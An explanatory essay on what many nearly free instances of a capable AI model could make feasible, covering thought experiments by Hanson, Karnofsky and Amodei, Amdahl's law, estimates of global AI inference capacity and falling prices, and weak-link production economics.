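# What Becomes Feasible When Many Copies of a Capable AI Can Run Almost for Free

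## The question and the thought experiments behind it

A trained AI model is a computer file. Any number of computers can run the same file at the same time, and each running copy is called an instance. Training is the long and expensive process that produces the file, and inference is running the trained model to do work. Developers measure and price inference in tokens, units of text roughly three quarters of a word long. An agent is an instance that has a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, and works through many steps by itself.

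A hospital that wants another surgeon must wait years for one to train or hire one away from another hospital, whereas a company that wants another instance of an AI model needs only available computer chips. Suppose that an AI system does desk work as well as a skilled professional, that a million instances of it can run at once, and that each costs almost nothing. What could people then do that they cannot do now? How close the world is to this scenario depends on chips, electricity and prices. But even if the scenario held exactly, whether a given project became feasible would depend on why it is not feasible now.

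### Why projects stay undone

Most large projects that nobody attempts face more than one of these obstacles:

- Too much labour. The work is easy but there is far too much of it, like reading every page in a national archive.
- Not worth an expert's time. A specialist could finish the job in an afternoon, but the afternoon costs more than the result is worth. A bug in a program with forty users stays unfixed for this reason.
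- Too many serial steps. A serial step cannot start until an earlier one has finished. A plant breeder has to grow one generation before crossing it to get the next.
- Missing knowledge or data. Nobody has taken the measurement, or nobody knows how to.
- Scarce physical inputs, such as laboratory space, copper or land.
- No permission. A regulator, a court, an owner or a patient can refuse.
- No one able to judge the result. A thousand-page answer is of little use to people who cannot tell whether it is right.

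Cheap AI instances directly remove the shortage of labour and the high price of an expert's time. Both problems depend on the cost of an hour of skilled desk work. When that hour costs almost nothing, it becomes worth repairing even a program with only forty users.

Running many copies only partly removes the other obstacles. A million instances can find some missing knowledge by reading documents that no one has read together, but they cannot find a measurement that nobody took. They can draft a permit application but cannot grant the permit. They can check results as well as produce them if a computer can do the checking, as when a program has to pass a set of tests. If checking takes an experienced person, more instances mostly add to the work waiting for that person.

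### Copies of people

The idea of copying a skilled worker is older than the AI systems that now make it practical. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) imagines a world of "ems", or brain emulations, which are computer models that mimic the signals of one particular human brain closely enough to have that person's habits and style of thought. Ems would need cheap computers, very detailed brain scans and a working model of every kind of brain cell. In the Scientific American interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson guessed that all three would arrive within roughly a century.

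An employer in this world trains one em for a job and copies it a million times, so it pays for the training only once. Most of the work is done by "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a workday and end or retire by its close. Many of their tasks last about one subjective hour. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but nobody learns anything from the tasks they do. A company that starts an AI agent for one task and shuts it down afterwards is using something very like a spur.

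In Hanson's scenario, copies of emulated human brains, or "ems", still cost money to run. Wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware, and employers usually make an em only for a job worth a few times that cost, so some work is too trivial to justify making one. Hanson also assumes competitive markets, light regulation, and brains that remain too poorly understood to redesign, which leaves ems roughly as clever as the best people scanned.

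Its most famous prediction is an economy that doubles every few weeks, mainly because factories could turn out workers as fast as machines. Hanson derives the figure from the time factories would need to duplicate their own mass and from the trend across past economic eras. The economist Bryan Caplan replied at Econlib (2016) that monthly doubling is an extraordinary claim and that Hanson has nothing like the extraordinary evidence it requires. Caplan has a point, since a handful of past eras is weak evidence for a trend. But the argument about which jobs become worth doing does not depend on the growth rate.

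Holden Karnofsky's 2021 essay *The Duplicator* replaces the technology with a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. A person walks in and two identical people walk out, both adults with the same memories. The machine can make any number of copies, though each has "some noticeable cost". Karnofsky starts from the claim that much of the economy revolves around a few overbooked people, with whole staffs devoted to saving their time. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing method CRISPR, could follow up every experiment the original has no time for, and also take up physics or computer science.

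Karnofsky then turns to growth. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output. This loop stopped when richer families began to have fewer children. The Duplicator would restart it, because extra output could again be used to make more people. In one worked example, 100 people produce 100 units of resources in the first year, every ten units are enough to make one more copy, and the group's new ideas raise productivity by 5%. Growth starts slowly, but the numbers eventually become too large for the spreadsheet. Karnofsky concedes that ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, in which case the population has to grow faster than the difficulty.

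Unlike an AI instance, these duplicated people have bodies, which matters a good deal for the list above. A copy of Doudna can pipette, visit a factory or sit with a patient, so the Duplicator relieves shortages of physical labour as well as of thought. An instance on a server needs a robot or a person to do any of that.

### A country of geniuses in a datacenter

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applied the idea to AI models in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay describes a model that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and carries out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. The computers used to train it can then run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed,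 either on separate tasks or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, puts the country's population at 50 million for illustration.

This description combines more instances, faster instances and more able instances. The distinction matters because a project may need one and gain nothing from the others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the book, illustrates it with a better baker, who may bake cakes faster, bake more of them, or bake better ones. The guide also gives the example of finding a single fact on the internet. Someone who works ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would. Greater ability is harder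 to measure, but it shows in finishing tasks that slower or more numerous workers never would.

The question here assumes that each copy has only the ability of a skilled professional, which is less than Amodei assumes. It is almost entirely about what the number of copies makes feasible.

Amodei does not think that the country of geniuses could do everything at once. Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds when the other inputs stay fixed (an air force short of planes gains nothing from more pilots), and Amodei asks the same about extra intelligence. The essay lists five things that limit the return:

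- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies moving under each other's gravity, tiny errors compound, so an enormous increase in computing power buys a forecast only slightly further ahead.
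- Constraints from humans, which include clinical-trial law, people's habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei's examples of good technology held back by regulation or misplaced fear are nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum of energy.

The list overlaps heavily with the obstacles above, but it omits the difficulty of judging whether the work is right. That omission matters more for a million merely competent professionals than for a model smarter than any Nobel laureate.

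Amodei then argues that most of these limits weaken over time as intelligence "routes around" them, and that only physical laws are absolute. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals, build the bigger accelerator sooner, or help reform the clinical-trial system. Amodei adds that many of biology's great discoveries did not depend on one another, so scientists could have pursued them in parallel. His main example is CRISPR, which biologists had known of in bacteria since the 1980s but did not turn into a gene-editing tool for another 25 years.

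The main disagreement is over how fast such detours open up. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), agreed with much of the essay but saw human imperfections and legal and institutional constraints as tighter limits, so he expected slower progress. The essay doesn't settle this. The 25-year delay over CRISPR supports Amodei on research, because it shows that a shortage of attention can hold back a discovery, but it doesn't show whether a legislature will change its trial rules any sooner because the drafting is free.

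### Two objections to the premise

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, argued that such a country cannot be built from today's kind of AI. Writing in the newsletter Programmable Mutter soon after Amodei's first essay appeared, he compared AI developers to Renaissance magicians who mistook clever automata for living things. In his view, language models only imitate intelligence. They match patterns in text, their apparent reasoning breaks in ways that human reasoning does not, and more data and computing will never make them really intelligent. Farrell expected investors to reach the same conclusion fairly soon and the technology's perceived value to crash. He called his position a bet and allowed that other routes to machine intelligence might exist.

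The best reply is what the models have done since. Noah Smith, an economics writer, opens a 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion with an AI model's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for 87 years, and AI's solution to an important open question in quantum cryptography. Smith also describes a huge boom in data-centre building, where Farrell had predicted a crash. Whether the model that found the disproof truly thinks is still open to dispute, but the answer hardly affects whether a project is feasible, provided the work survives checking.

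Smith's own objection starts by granting that machines are now cleverer than people and asking why so little has changed. One possible explanation is bottlenecks of the kind Amodei lists. Smith takes up a more radical one, that intelligence itself has diminishing returns because a given body of data holds limited information, and past some point a better mind extracts hardly any more from it. The AI researcher François Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, which makes little difference once the ball is nearly a sphere. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith also cites, expect that AI will never meaningfully beat trained human teams at forecasting elections, because most of the remaining error is chance.

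Smith answers this objection in the same essay, arguing that diminishing returns to ability would not cap the gains from having more minds. The number of human minds depends on birth rates, which are falling, whereas anyone with capital can build another data centre and run more agents. Smith writes that this is not free but has no fixed limit, as though someone had found a way to manufacture land in the middle of any city.

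Smith adds two gains that do not require superior intellect. One would come from collecting know-how. At a firm like the German glassmaker Zeiss, this consists of thousands of small tricks spread across employees who could not write them down, and AI with enough sensors might collect and improve on them. The other would come from finding regularities too diffuse for a person to grasp, which Smith calls "cloud laws". Human language seems to follow such laws, but whether much else does is a guess. The argument from quantity is the strongest of the three because it requires only machines as good as the ones that exist. It does not solve the data problem, however, because a million copies reading the same incomplete records would all be missing the same information.

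### Amdahl's law

How much does a project gain, then, from sheer numbers? Computer engineers met the question in the 1960s, when they began to consider joining many processors together, and the standard answer carries the name of the computer architect Gene Amdahl. Let p be the share of a job that many workers can do at the same time, and n the number of workers. Call the time that one worker needs for the whole job 1. The share that nobody can divide, 1 − p, takes as long as before, and the divisible share shrinks to p/n. Dividing the old time by the new gives

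speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If a project would take one worker 100 weeks and 95 of those weeks can be divided among AI instances, a million instances finish the divisible part in about one minute. The other five weeks remain, so the speed-up is 1/(0.05 + 0.00000095), or just under 20. Ten instances make the project 6.9 times as fast, a hundred 16.8 times and a thousand 19.6 times, so the remaining 999,000 add less than 0.4 to the speed-up. If only half the work is divisible, no number of instances can more than double the speed.

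Faster instances can shorten the five serial weeks, which more instances cannot do. If those weeks consist of thinking, and each instance thinks ten times as fast as a person, they shrink to half a week and the speed-up rises to 200. If they are spent waiting for cells to grow in a dish, faster thinking does not shorten them. More able instances might also find a method with fewer serial steps, which would raise p. Amodei's claim about routing around constraints is of this kind.

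Some problems may have to be solved largely step by step, however many processors are available. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) use Sudoku as an example. A stack of easy puzzles and one very hard puzzle can take the same total computation, but many blanks in the easy puzzles can be filled independently, while each blank in the hard one depends on the others. Extra processors therefore help only with the easy stack. The paper formally defines a problem as parallel if a circuit of manageable size can solve it in a number of successive layers that grows far more slowly than the problem does, and as inherently serial otherwise. Its examples of serial problems include predicting how a large group of colliding particles will move. Mathematicians believe, but have not proved, that some otherwise tractable problems are serial in this sense. The definition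 also concerns the worst case, and Liu and colleagues note that parallel computation may still find an approximate answer that is good enough in practice.

Amdahl's formula assumes that coordinating workers takes no time, so real teams should do worse. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested this on teams of one to five AI agents running the same model. Each team had 20 small programming tasks, assigned in advance. In one version, 18 of the tasks were independent, and in another, 16 depended on one another. The mostly independent version gained the most from extra agents and the mostly dependent one gained almost nothing, as the formula predicts. Even with mostly independent tasks, the typical speed-up was about 2.2, significantly below the formula's ceiling, though teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on their own showed no significant shortfall.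 These teams were far smaller than a million agents, and agents that have to divide up the work themselves lose more time because they overwrite each other's files and wait for each other's messages.

All this applies to one project of fixed size. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with more processors tend to take on bigger jobs. If the work grows to fill a fixed amount of time, with serial steps taking 5% of that time and all million instances busy for the rest, they do about 950,000 times as much work as one instance would. A million instances are therefore well suited to a million small, separate projects, but they would not finish one intricate project anywhere near a million times sooner.

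That escape is limited if each piece of work needs a person's attention. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) treats human judgement as the serial share in Amdahl's law. It models a task as a series of decisions. The agent can guess what its user wants in the routine decisions, but a person has to make the novel ones and inspect at least some fraction of the output. Human effort therefore grows in proportion to the size of the task. Better agents reduce the effort per decision, from 0.84 units to 0.36 in one pair of simulations, but total effort still grows in proportion to task size. Liang applies similar reasoning to Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in biology in five to ten years, arguing that it would take years rather than months because each insight depends on the one before.

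The conclusion follows almost entirely from the assumptions, as Liang acknowledges. It would be weaker if the agent learned its user's wishes during the task. Automatic checking can remove most of the inspection, though someone still has to decide what to ask for. Without either, one person spending ten minutes on each result would need about 83 years of full-time work to check a million results.

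## How many instances could run, and what they would cost

### One training run, many instances

To train a model, a developer passes trillions of tokens through it and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Running the finished model takes less computation because the parameters no longer need adjusting. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running takes two. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 200 billion tokens a day. The same chips could then run the model for up to 600 billion tokens a day. In practice they process fewer, because a model writes one token at a time and the chips are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory. Even so, any company with enough chips to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day)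 can also run a very large number of instances of it.

Developers commonly use tens of thousands of chips to train a capable AI model but, according to the research group Epoch AI, only a few dozen to run a copy. That copy also serves many users at once. The chips fetch the model's parameters from memory to produce a token, and a single fetch can serve every request in progress. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 chips. If every request contains 8,000 tokens, the rack can in theory produce more tokens with each added user until about 870 are sharing it. With 25,000 tokens per request, the limit is about 130. Each user's session can do separate work, so each counts as an instance.

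Epoch AI also argues that extra chips should bring more than proportional gains. If T is the compute spent on training a model and I is the compute spent on running it, then

output is proportional to I × T^c

The formula assumes that running twice as many copies doubles the output, which Amdahl's law rules out for a single intricate project. The exponent c measures how well training compute (T) substitutes for running compute (I). At c = 1, which is roughly Epoch's estimate, a developer who spends ten times as much on training needs only a tenth as much compute to run the model for the same result, and doubling both T and I quadruples the output. This tradeoff holds only within a few factors of ten.

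### How many workers one company could run

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many human workers OpenAI's chips could match. It divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day by the number a person processes in a working day.

Epoch estimated the first number in two ways, from OpenAI's computing capacity and from usage of its models. OpenAI had chips equivalent to about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100s available for inference, enough for around 10^25 operations a day at the low efficiency typical of inference. GPT-5, then the company's leading model, probably needed 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, which gives 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. For the usage estimate, ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, or 16 trillion tokens at 4,000 tokens per message. Software developers who pay for direct access to the model through an API might add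 another quarter, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

The second number is harder to estimate because nobody knows how many tokens a person thinks in. Epoch first used the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute. That is about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, and dividing by it gives 80 million workers. But one of GPT-5's tokens may not achieve as much as a token's worth of human thinking, so Epoch also made an estimate from the number of tokens GPT-5 uses to complete tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has timed people on software tasks and given models the same tasks. On tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens, which is equivalent to 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. That gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

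Epoch's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. The interval is so wide because the answer moves a long way with the assumptions:

| Tokens produced per day | Tokens in a human working day | Equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|
| 19 trillion | 240,000 (speed of thought) | 80 million |
| 19 trillion | 800,000 (software tasks, low) | 24 million |
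| 19 trillion | 8 million (software tasks, high) | 2.4 million |
| 10 trillion | 8 million | 1.25 million |
| 100 trillion | 240,000 | 420 million |

The number of tokens in a day's work varies more than thirtyfold, depending on the work. GPT-5 translates a document with far fewer tokens than a human translator would use in thinking, for example, while a long search for a bug may take it many more. Better information about OpenAI's chips would therefore not narrow the estimate much. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the company's total stock at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, compared with the 1.1 million used in the October estimate, and that difference alone would raise the number of instances by roughly half.

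Some earlier estimates divided the available computing power by that of a human brain instead of counting tokens. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, which is very uncertain, OpenAI's chips would match only about 100,000 workers.

### How many agents the world's chips could run

Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate covers the whole world and starts from the supply of high-bandwidth memory. AI chips need this memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Epoch AI found that four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the supply in 2025. All three major memory manufacturers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to continue through 2027. Memory shipments therefore limit how many AI chips can be made.

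*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) converts the memory shipments projected for 2025 through 2027 into a number of chips, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip could run at once. The result, as given in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, is 33 million to 171 million simultaneous frontier agents. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a full-time employee, so these agents would work as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper and more efficient model, and those agents would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. Slow data centre construction could delay this.

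The growth from 7 million workers to hundreds of millions comes partly from differences in how the two figures were calculated. The earlier figure covers one company's chips in 2025 and includes an attempt to adjust for how much work the tokens do. The later one covers three years of worldwide chip production and counts only hours, so an hour in which an agent makes no progress counts the same as an hour in which it does a day's work.

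The figures for agents also depend on how much text each one must keep in memory. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could have produced 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 if requests were short. If each request carried 128,000 tokens, as a long programming session easily can, the same chips would have produced only 500 million. At 35 tokens a second per session, roughly the slowest speed that users accept, they could have run about 570 million sessions with short requests or 14 million with long ones. A project can therefore run many times more instances if each one only needs to read a page than if each must remember a week of work.

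Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's raw computing power rose 2.6-fold and its capacity to run agents grew almost twice as much.

### Falling prices for old abilities

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for an hour-long debugging job, while GPT-5, at $10 per million tokens, would cost $1 to $10. At that price, a million digital workers, each doing the equivalent of 2,000 hours of human work a year, would cost $2 billion to $20 billion a year. That is a small fraction of what the engineers would cost, but only governments and very large companies could spend that much on one project.

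The price of having AI do the same work falls very fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Two years of 13-fold declines would cut the cost of those million workers to between $12 million and $120 million, which a university or a mid-sized company might pay.

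The decline is steepest just after a model first reaches a given score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. They also caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what people pay for AI.

An index of market prices shows a much slower fall. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, adjusted them for benchmark performance, and found that they fell by about half each year. Part of the gap arises because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu tracks posted prices across the market. Zhu's estimate also depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. Excluding those whose answers may have leaked into training data barely changes the models' ranking, but it shifts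 the estimated yearly price change by an amount equal to two-thirds of the decline.

### Why the newest abilities stay expensive

Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and their token use rose faster than the price per token fell. People also give newer models longer jobs, which need even more tokens.

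The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the newest abilities may arrive at a high price per task because developers obtain them partly by letting a model reason for longer. An AI model might then first match a skilled professional at close to the professional's wage, so relatively few copies would run at first.

Results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, support Ord's argument. O’Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that the model ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, and averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per task. It generated almost four times as many tokens as the median model, and its output cost $40 per million tokens, four times the price Epoch used in its calculation for GPT-5. At the average cost per task, a million tasks would cost $26.5 million.

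Li and Bye's figures also imply high prices for frontier agents. They calculated that if only a fifth of the chips earned money, at current API prices, revenue would be between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. Divided among a fifth of the agents, this comes to between $9 and $90 for each hour an agent runs. That is far from free, although an agent may do several hours of human work in that time.

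Both trends can hold at once, because one describes the price of a fixed ability and the other describes the price of the best model available. At the rate that Roodman and Bye found for new abilities, work that costs $26.54 today would cost about 35 cents in a year. A project that needs only the ability of last year's models, such as reading typed forms, can count on almost free instances fairly soon. The price of a project that needs the best model may not fall at all as long as the people running it keep moving to the newest one. When an older model's ability is enough, waiting a year can save more money than careful engineering.

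### The opportunity cost of compute

Even if a company already owns its chips and pays nothing for electricity, an instance takes up chip time that the company could use for something else or rent out. The value of the best alternative is the opportunity cost of compute, and it depends on how much other people want the chips. For example, repairing a program with forty users might take a few minutes of chip time. If a bank would pay $20 for those minutes, the repair costs $20, however cheap the hardware was.

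Demand for the chips is currently high. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the supply of tokens from a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while rough measures of demand, such as the number of tokens Google processes, were growing about tenfold. Apple reportedly lets some software engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day. Anthropic has cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to use its models at other times. Epoch expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models. Their owners would then reserve them for the most valuable work, and everyday users would move to smaller models, which are improving quickly.

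This matters most for projects whose results are useful but not very profitable, because they have to compete with every other use of the same chips. Many of them can avoid the strongest competition. A project to read an archive, for example, doesn't need answers at a particular hour, so it can run a smaller model on spare capacity overnight.

AI developers face the same choice among their own projects. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, projects that by the end of 2027 the leading company will run about a million copies of its best model at 50 times human speed, using only 6% of its compute. The company has other uses for the rest, including experiments, which compete for chips with the copies doing research. The economist Pascual Restrepo bases a model of growth on this kind of comparison, valuing human work by the compute needed to replace it.

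The shortage might not last. Li and Bye point out that if leading developers' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, well short of the trillions that their calculation implies. Demand may fail to catch up with the chips now on order, leaving a glut of agents. Investors would suffer, but a glut would do more than any improvement in chips to make instances nearly free, because idle chips have almost no better use.

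### Whether an instance equals a worker

Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers applies only to tasks that the models can already do. As Epoch AI said, those workers could not have done the jobs of 7 million people. For example, a model that uses few tokens to debug a program may be unable to plan the program's next version, however many tokens it uses.

Benchmarks that resemble paid work do not show how large this gap is. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three of them and concluded that high scores would show that AI is useful, but not that it can automate whole professions. The tasks come with clear instructions and most of the material they require, whereas an employee often has to find out what the task is.

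In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tested AI agents on three tasks that people there had done, favouring ones that demand long planning, creativity or taste. Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task trying to get the agents to complete it alone. The agents failed all three, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) expanded the trial into a standing set of tests, the Epoch Automation Reports. The tests use tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. A model has to gather the same context and use the same tools as an employee would, and Epoch holds its work to the same standards. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

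*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports a test of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's overall index of AI ability. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Epoch is one small research organisation whose work is probably harder to hand over to AI than most office work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and says its gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. Work that scores 65% may also be very valuable to an employer who has someone to finish it.

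Those gaps are more serious, though, for a project that relies on many instances than they would be in a human workforce. An employer with a thousand workers can expect some to be good at what others are bad at, but a thousand instances of one model share the same training and much the same weaknesses. Running more of them helps only if the model sometimes succeeds and a person or program can identify the successful attempts.

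## The economics of a project when one input is nearly free

If AI instances became as good as a skilled professional and almost free, most projects would still need other things, such as materials, permission, and someone to tell good results from bad ones. How much a project gains when only one of its inputs becomes nearly free depends on how far that input can make up for a shortage of the others.

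Sometimes more of a cheap input cannot make up for a shortage or failure elsewhere in a project. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 because cold weather had made a rubber O-ring seal too brittle to work. Better engines would not have helped. The accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory of production, in which one failed step can spoil the work of all the rest. Economists now use the term "weak link" for an essential task that stays scarce when the other tasks become cheap.

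### The weak-link model

A production function is a formula that converts the work done on each task into an amount of output. Leaving out some weights, the one that Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use for weak links is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is the output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i done, and Σ adds up all the tasks. The number σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below one, every task is essential, and an unlimited amount of one task still yields a limited output.

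The formula is easiest to follow when σ is 0.5, because both exponents are then −1:

1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + 1/Y₃ + …

Take a project with ten equally important tasks and ten workers on each, where every worker does one unit of work a week. Each task adds 1/10 to the sum, so the sum is 1, and the project's output, which is 1 divided by the sum, is also 1. If AI instances do an unlimited amount of the first task, its term drops to zero, the sum falls to 9/10, and output rises to only 1.11. If they take over nine of the tasks, the sum falls to 1/10 and output rises to 10. Output can't rise further while the tenth task still has only ten workers.

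The same steps give a general rule. In a competitive market, each task's share of the total cost equals its share of the sum inside the brackets. Let s be the combined cost share of the tasks that become unlimited. Since σ is below one, the inner exponent is negative, so the terms for those tasks shrink to zero and the sum falls to 1 − s of its old value. Applying the outer exponent gives

new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

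When σ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 1/(1−s), which equals 10 for s = 0.9, as in the example. Amdahl's law gives the same formula for the maximum speedup of a job with a divisible share s.

### Infinite software

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has used this rule to argue that even spectacular progress in one kind of work may do little for the whole economy. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. Although the computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, a person still has to decide which one to invert.

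Jones's best-known example is infinite software. Software makes up about 2% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. In slides from May 2026, Jones therefore concludes that infinite software would make people just 2% richer, assuming σ is 0.5. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is 0.9%.

The rule gives very different answers for larger shares and higher values of σ. Each number below is how many times its old size output becomes:

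| σ | s = 2% | s = one-third | s = one-half | s = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8 | 1,000 |

The managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay reports a second example from it on the blog Conversable Economist. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by 19%. The formula gives the same figure if σ is 0.2. Jones and Tonetti work through a similar case. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, and they suppose that AI does half of that work, so s is one-third. With σ at 0.3, the formula again gives a gain of 19%, though they report 18%. The two 19% results match by coincidence, since a share of one-half with σ at 0.3 would give 35%.

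### When the freed workers move

All these figures assume that people stop working once AI takes over their tasks. In the ten-task project, 90 of the 100 workers would be idle. If they can all do the tenth task, it has 100 workers instead of ten, and output rises to 100.

For the general case, let L be the total amount of human labour, spread evenly over equally important tasks, and let α be the share of tasks that AI makes unlimited. The workers crowd into the remaining 1 − α of the tasks, so each of those gets 1/(1−α) times as much labour as before. Multiplying this by the earlier gain, in which α takes the place of s, raises the ceiling on output to

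L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

Suppose 90% of the tasks are automated and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5. Output rises 10-fold if the workers on automated tasks are not reassigned, and 100-fold if they move to the remaining tasks. For any σ, reassignment multiplies the gain by 1/(1−α), where α is the share of tasks automated, because the whole workforce is concentrated on the remaining share. In Jones and Tonetti's model, past automation raised labour productivity in the same way.

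The 100-fold figure is a ceiling because it assumes that every freed worker is as good at the last task as the people already doing it, and that the task needs only labour. People whom AI frees from cognitive work, for example, could move into physical jobs, but they would have to share the existing machines and buildings. If half the workforce moved this way in Jones and Tonetti's example, the model would give a gain of about 48%, which is more than 19% but less than the 78% that the ceiling formula gives for a third of all tasks.

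When one input to a project becomes nearly free, the gain often depends on whether the money saved can buy more of the other inputs. Consider a team recording a language that has five fluent speakers left. If AI transcribes and translates the recordings for nothing, the team can spend the transcribers' salaries on more recording trips, but no amount of money will produce a sixth speaker. The savings may therefore ease the limit set by travel, but the project is still limited by the time those five people can give.

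### Evidence from past automation

The argument is older than today's AI models. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treated AI as the latest stage of an automation process at least 200 years old, and their model already contained bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti add measurements. Those given here come from their March 2026 version, which they marked as preliminary. They released a newer one through the National Bureau of Economic Research in November.

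To measure how much work machines have taken over, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several American industries and judge how much of each task machines did in different years. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business as a whole in 1950 and about four-fifths in 2023. Combining these shares with official statistics, they estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

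They then calculated what would have happened if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used. The economy would have missed at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Improving those machines would soon have brought hardly any benefit, because the tasks still done by people would have limited total output.

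Jones and Tonetti called ChatGPT's estimates of how quickly automation happened the key "weak link" in their results. If the true rate was half what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The smallest gap in any sector was 5 points in the paper's January version and is about 3 in the March version.

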